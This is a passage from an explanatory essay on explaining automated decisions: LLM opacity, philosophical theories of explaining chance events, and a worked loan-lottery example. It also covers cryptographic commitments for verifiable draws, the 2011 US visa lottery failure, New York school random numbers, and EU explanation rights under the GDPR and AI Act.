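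The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that this opacity is temporary. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), he adds a time limit to Humphreys's definition, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey its steps in time. He calls opacity in this sense "a design feature of contemporary LLMs", because neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output as it appears. He thinks they may not always be able to follow them afterwards either.

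Schliesser's main worry is that people may be unable to learn from language models' failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder, which is called a black box even though its purpose is to help explain the crash. Schliesser sees no equivalent recorder for language models, so when one contributes to a disaster, investigators may establish what it produced but not which instructions or internal states led to that output. He also expects organisations to redesign their work around these models, which would replace steps that people can survey with steps they can't.

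The time limit makes his definition very broad. The loan program also finishes long before anyone could watch it work, and Creel's reply to Humphreys, that a programmer can read the log afterwards, applies here too. A company that runs its own model can store the text, settings, random numbers and weights, and can replay the run exactly if it fixes the order of addition. Investigators would then have a complete record that they could only partly interpret. This supports Schliesser's worry about learning from failure, but the difficulty is in interpreting the record rather than making it.

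One reader of his essay objected that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. Another asked whether the same complaint would apply to cars, televisions and refrigerators, which most owners don't understand either. A third answered that experts can usually find out why a refrigerator failed, so the owner's ignorance doesn't matter. A specialist in operations research added that developers train an ordinary prediction model for the question it will answer, whereas they train a language model first to predict text and then to meet targets that the company may not disclose. A good record on those targets is little evidence of how well the model explains loan refusals.

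Wood and Rebera (2026) are more pessimistic in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They hold that language models are opaque in practice, because nobody could examine so many weights and connections, and in principle, so that no user or developer can understand them. Part of their argument is that machine-learning systems set some of their own program during training, and people may not know where each part came from.

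The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about principle doesn't follow. Training also set the loan model's 0.8, yet a loan officer can easily read it. Another of their reasons is that the relevant mathematics may not yet be known, but that could change. Schliesser himself told a reader that he didn't want to rule out future developments that would make the internal steps easier to audit.

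Some evidence of partial understanding already exists. Researchers have found features that people can name and circuits that can perform a task alone, although neither kind of result is unique. Resampling can identify a sentence that changes the outcome. In another reply to Schliesser's essay, a reader described using a model's chain of thought to find out why it had approved a romantic story. The instructions had asked only about explicit sex, and the chain showed the model applying them literally, so the reader could see which instruction to change. Each of these results explains one behaviour or one part of a model, and none would let an officer work out the score of 2 for "missed".

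Wood and Rebera recommend relying on the judgement of the people who use opaque systems, and they warn that this judgement is a limited resource. In one of their examples, a security system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard checks the video and sees no weapon. The guard doesn't need to know why the system made the mistake. Similarly, the lender's officer can't say why the network produced a letter giving low income as the main reason, but she can check the two lines of the loan formula, see that they don't include income, and throw the letter away.

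## Explaining a single decision that involved chance

Ana and Ben, two invented applicants, each missed two payments last year and have spent four years in their current jobs. The loan formula gives both a risk of 0.31. In its lottery, the lender drew u = 0.25 for Ana and refused her, then drew u = 0.60 for Ben and gave him a loan. Ana hears about this and asks why.

An officer can explain the 0.31 to her, but Ben had the same 0.31, so the number doesn't explain why their outcomes differed. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem in physics, where one atom may decay today while an identical atom beside it lasts another billion years.

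### Whether an unlikely event has an explanation

Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, treated explanations as arguments. His inductive-statistical model explains a single chance event by combining a statistical law with the facts of the case. Together they must be enough to infer the event with near certainty. For example, 99% of people with glandular fever get swollen lymph glands, so the fever explains why a patient has them. If a patient has the fever but no swelling, the model doesn't explain why the swelling is absent.

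Ana's refusal had a probability of only 31%, so on this model nobody can explain it. Ben's approval, at 69%, was not nearly certain either. The officer could explain why an applicant with a 99% risk was refused in the lottery, but not why the same applicant was approved.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, found it hard to believe Hempel's view that we can explain only highly probable outcomes. Suppose a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, we can explain why it landed on red but not why it landed on black, although the same kind of spin produces both. We also can't explain why it landed on any particular red stop, since each has a probability of 1%, even though landing on red requires landing on one of them.

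Hempel's explanations also depend on what the explainer knows. If we learn that Jones had glandular fever before without any swelling, and that 90% of such people don't swell the second time either, the old explanation no longer holds. In the loan lottery, an officer who has only Ana's file sees a 31% chance of refusal and can't explain why she was refused. A colleague with the log knows that u was 0.25, and the software refuses everyone with Ana's record and that draw, so for him the refusal was certain.

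Railton wanted explanations that are true or false whatever anyone knows, and that work for improbable events too. His example is the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so a decay at any given moment is extremely unlikely. His explanation has four parts:

1. Physical theory shows how a particle can escape from the nucleus, and gives every nucleus of this kind the same small probability of decaying in a given time.
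2. This was a nucleus of that kind.
3. So it had that probability of decaying.
4. In brackets, as an addition to the argument: it did decay.

For Ana, the officer would first show how the formula and the draw give everyone with her record a 31% chance of refusal. The officer would then say that Ana has that record, so she had a 31% chance (and the draw resulted in refusal). The explanation for Ben would be identical except for the words in brackets. Railton would see nothing wrong with that, because he thought anyone who wants a sufficient reason for one outcome over the other is asking for "chances without chance".

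The first part provides most of the explanation. A falling barometer lets us predict bad weather without explaining it, and Railton thought that even a law linking air pressure to the weather explains little until someone shows how the pressure affects the weather. Similarly, a letter saying only that the lender refuses 31% of people like Ana would help her predict a refusal but wouldn't explain it. She would learn more if the lender told her how missed payments affect the score and how the software uses the random number.

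Strictly, Railton's model doesn't apply to most computer lotteries. It requires real physical chance, and a computer that calculates u from a seed is deterministic. So the officer can give an ordinary deductive explanation: the seed gives a draw of 0.25, the formula gives a risk of 0.31, and the software refuses anyone whose draw is below their risk. Railton's model would apply if the lender took its random numbers from a quantum measurement.

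### Why the lender refused Ana, and why it didn't approve her

Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. If an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver together cause a car crash, mentioning any one of them partly explains it. Often, though, people want to know only why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis explained that he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because a university there had invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it would equally have helped cause a trip to one of the other places.

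A plain question asks why something happened, and a contrastive one asks why it happened instead of something else. According to *The Explanation of Chance Events* (1999), Lewis used this distinction to resolve a dilemma. If chance events have no explanation, we have to give up many of our everyday explanations, since chance seems to play a part in most things. If they do have one, it is hard to see in what sense they happened by chance. Lewis answered that we can explain why a chance event happened but not why it happened instead of its alternative.

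If Ana asks why the lender refused her, a useful answer is that her two missed payments raised her chance of refusal from 8% to 31% and that the lender had decided to run a lottery. These facts don't explain why it refused her instead of approving her, because both would also have been true if it had approved her, and only the draw would have been different.

If the draw was truly random, the officer can't explain it any further. If it came from a seed, she can answer that u was 0.25, but Ana can then ask why it was 0.25 and why the lender used that seed. The seed may have come from another chance event, or somebody at the lender may have picked it.

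Ana may also want to compare herself with another person. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science (not the Lipton who wrote about model interpretability), gives the example of Smith, who contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, when Jones did not. We can explain the contrast because only Smith had untreated syphilis. Ana's file doesn't differ from Ben's in any such way. But the lottery would have approved an applicant with no missed payments and a risk of 8% on the same draw of 0.25. The missed payments made the difference between that applicant and Ana, provided the code uses the same "below" rule for both, which we can't tell from the probabilities alone.

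All these accounts explain the refusal without justifying it. Ana could follow every step and still object that a lender shouldn't draw lots. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) say in *Accountable Algorithms* that anyone overseeing a random process should find out why it needs randomness, then check that the process serves that purpose. Tax authorities choose some audits at random so that cheats can't be sure of avoiding one. A visa lottery divides a limited number of places among equally deserving people. Our lender wants to learn how risky applicants repay, and an honest explanation would include the fact that this benefits the lender more than it benefits Ana.

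### How to rig a lottery without leaving a trace

A single refusal is very weak evidence about whether a lottery was honest. Kroll and colleagues point out that any result a random process could have produced looks proper. Ana would get the same letter from an honest lottery, which would refuse her 31% of the time, as from an officer with a grudge, who would refuse her every time.

A dishonest operator can choose the random number directly, or rerun the program until the result suits him, which a computer can do thousands of times in minutes. He can also reorder the applicants so that his favourites get the good draws. A court convicted an employee of the American Multi-State Lottery Association of installing software on the computer that controlled the draw and using its output to buy winning tickets.

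If the program draws a new random number each time, publishing its code wouldn't show which number it used for a particular decision. Storing the seed would let others reproduce that number, but it wouldn't show whether the lender had tried several seeds before choosing that one.

### Sealing a secret before the draw

The remedy is a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. A program turns the secret into a short string of characters that the lender can publish. Nobody can work out the secret from the string, and the lender can't later produce a different secret that matches it. When the lender later reveals the secret and a key, anyone can check that they match the string.

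Adapted to the loan lottery, the procedure has six steps:

1. Before applications close, the lender chooses a secret seed and publishes a commitment to it. It also commits to the program that calculates the risk and makes the decision.
2. Each applicant gets a number. When applications close, the lender commits to the full list of applicants, with the facts it has recorded about each.
3. At a time announced in advance, somebody outside the lender draws a random number in public, for example by rolling dice in front of witnesses.
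4. The lender combines its secret seed, the public number and each application number to get each applicant's u, and makes its decisions.
5. The lender reveals the seed and the key, and anyone who likes can check them against the commitment.
6. Ana calculates her own u and compares it with 0.31.

Here is a toy version, in which combining the numbers just means adding them and keeping the last two digits:

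| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's secret seed | 58 | 58 |
| Public number | 55 | 55 |
| Application number | 12 | 47 |
| Total | 125 | 160 |
| u | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The lender can't steer this result through its choice of seed. Whatever seed it picks, the hundred possible public numbers from 0 to 99 give Ana each value of u from 0.00 to 0.99 exactly once, and 31 of them lead to a refusal. The secret seed protects against rigged dice, because someone who forces the public number to be 55 can't tell how it will affect Ana without knowing about the 58. The draw is fair if either number is random, as long as the lender and the dice roller aren't working together.

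The lender must fix its seed, and Ana must have her application number, before the public number is drawn. Otherwise, the lender could choose a seed that produced the result it wanted or give Ana a losing application number.

Simple addition would be a bad choice in practice, because anyone who knew Ana's draw and the two application numbers could work out Ben's draw. With only a hundred possible seeds, an outsider could also try each one against the commitment. Real systems use much longer secret seeds and combine the numbers with a function that scrambles them thoroughly.

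It is hard to find a public random number that everybody trusts. The American standards agency NIST publishes new random data every few minutes, but some people distrust it because of evidence that the National Security Agency put a secret weakness into an earlier NIST standard for random numbers. Physical draws can also fail, as in the 1969 lottery that chose young Americans for military service by birthday, which favoured some months over others though nobody had tampered with it. Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing several sources, perhaps including a short number that each applicant writes on the form.

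### What Ana can prove

If the check succeeds, Ana knows that nobody singled her out for refusal, because the lender fixed its seed in advance, her u followed from that seed and the public number, and the stated rule gives a refusal for 0.25 and 0.31.

There is still a gap between the fourth and fifth steps, because the lender sees all the results before it reveals the seed. If it dislikes them, it can claim to have lost the key and ask for a new draw. Others would know that something was wrong but couldn't tell what. The lender should say beforehand what it will do if the key is lost, and promising to approve every applicant in that case would remove most of the temptation to lie.

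Ana also can't check Ben's result without seeing his private file. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by showing other people that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The lender could use one to prove that its sealed program, applied to Ben's sealed file, gives the sealed decision.

These tools establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the lender applied the same announced rule to everybody. They don't show that the rule is a good one. All six steps would still succeed if the missed payments in Ana's file belonged to someone else, if the formula doubled every woman's risk, or if a neural network that nobody can follow had produced the 0.31.

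### The American visa draw of 2011

The United States gives out up to 50,000 permanent visas a year by lottery to people from countries that send few immigrants. For the 2012 programme it received almost 15 million applications, according to the D.C. Circuit (2012), the appeals court that heard a case about the draw. The State Department posted the results on 1 May 2011 and took them down four days later, after complaints that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won. The department voided the results and held a new draw. It explained in *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) that the results were not the fair, random selection that the law required.

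The cause was ordinary carelessness. *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), by the department's Inspector General, describes how managers dropped a commercial program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a new one. Because of a coding error, the new program drew 98% of its winners from entries made in the first two days, and often picked several people from one family. The same contractor wrote, tested and ran the program, while the company in charge of the old one was preparing to run the draw as usual.

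The tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. A program that picked people in alphabetical order would have passed both. Counting the winners by date of application would have exposed the error in minutes, without anyone reading the code.

Commitments alone would not have prevented this failure. If the department had sealed the faulty program in advance, rerunning it with the same inputs and random numbers would have reproduced the faulty list, and a proof that the sealed program had run would have been valid. Someone would still have had to compare the program with the law, which is why Kroll and colleagues also want an oversight body to audit the code. Publishing the ranking rule in words would have helped too, because outsiders could then have written their own programs and noticed that they got a different list.

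A commitment would do more to address some applicants' suspicion that the government favours particular people. Winners may also face reprisals at home from people who take a visa as a sign of secret collaboration with the United States, so they need a draw that anyone can check, including people who never applied.

### New York's school numbers

New York City assigns about 150,000 children a year to middle and high schools. Families list up to twelve schools in order of preference, and an algorithm matches them with places according to the schools' priorities. When a school has more applicants in a priority group than places for them, the algorithm chooses between them by random number. Each child has one number for all schools.

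*Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (Marian, 2023) describes how parents tried to see these numbers after the city began to rely on them more heavily in 2021. The education department said the numbers were truly random but that families would not understand them. Parents organised a campaign of freedom-of-information requests, and the department gave in. It first released numbers by email after that spring's results, and later showed them to every applicant before the lists were due.

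The parents received a number such as 6ba829b3-fa99-4752-a931-2119fb0c1fea, written in base 16, where the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. The department declined at first to say how it used the numbers, so Marian, a computer scientist, worked it out from admission results that families had sent in. The system compares the numbers from left to right and favors lower ones. A family can estimate its child's place in the order from the first two characters. Here 6b is 6 × 16 + 11 = 107, out of 256 possible pairs, so about 42% of children have a better number.

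Nobody can know a child's exact rank until all the applications are in, so the department refused to give families this percentage. But the uncertainty hardly matters, because in Marian's simulations the actual rank in a group of 60,000 applicants was very close to the estimate. Even at a school with 600 applicants, a number expected to fall in the 23rd percentile fell between the 21st and the 25th in 80% of simulations.

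The draw was honest, but secrecy about it made people think otherwise. Parents on internet forums became convinced that the long strings encoded facts about their children, or that the city favoured certain schools. Disclosure has only partly solved the problem. The city now has a page called *Random Numbers in Admissions* with a video about how it uses the numbers, but Chalkbeat's *Middle and high school admissions season is here* (2024) reported that parents still found them hard to decode and very stressful.

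Showing a child's number before the family submits its list works as a rough commitment, since the city can't change the number afterwards to suit the list. The city may not have intended this advantage. But showing the number early doesn't prove that the city drew it fairly. For that, families would need something like the sealed seed and the public dice.

In the loan lottery, the lender couldn't reveal draws before people apply, as New York does. If Ana knew in advance that her draw was 0.25, she could wait to apply until her risk fell below that, and the lender would no longer learn what it wanted to know about risky borrowers.

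### What European law asks of the lender

If the lender operates in the European Union, Ana has a legal right to some of this information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted those words in February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to a summary by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

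The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires the company to explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to Data Protection Hub's summary, the person has a right to an explanation but not to the algorithm itself. MLex, a legal news service, reported that a company can't simply refuse if it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, but has to inform an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

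The lender can't easily avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an officer sign each one. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

The lender could meet these requirements with a letter like this one:

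> Your file shows two missed payments last year and four years in your current job. We estimate that about 31 in 100 people with this record do not repay. We refuse some applicants at random, with a chance equal to their risk, to learn how the others repay. Your number in the draw was 0.25, and any number below 0.31 meant a refusal. With no missed payments, the limit would have been 0.08. You can ask us to correct your file, and you can check the draw on our website.

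The letter gives Ana the rule, the inputs and the draw, and it probably satisfies the GDPR. The two lines of the formula alone would probably not be enough, since many applicants couldn't follow them. Leaving out the draw seems equally risky. A letter that mentioned only missed payments and time in the job would explain how the software reached 31%, as it also did for Ben, but the procedure "actually applied" to Ana also included the draw. However, the Austrian case was about a credit score and involved no lottery, so a court could still take a different view.

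The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. The letter seems to cover both. Article 13 requires the system's supplier to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. Giving the lender the rule, the inputs and the draw is not enough, because the supplier's instructions must also cover the system's accuracy and limitations. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so a lender has to check which already apply.

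Every letter can be correct while the system as a whole goes wrong. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes an American insurer's tool for predicting how long elderly patients needed care. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one in five hundred patients appealed. Cofone therefore recommends publishing overall results and error rates, which can be done without revealing code. For the lottery, this could be a table comparing the refusal rate at each level of risk with the rate the rule implies. If the lender was refusing 45% of applicants with a 31% risk, the table would show it, even if no applicant checked a draw.

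The lender should also keep each draw on file in case an applicant's records turn out to be wrong. Suppose one of Ana's missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name. Her corrected risk is 17%, and her original draw of 0.25 is above that, so she should get the loan. If the lender drew a new number instead, it could refuse her again by chance.
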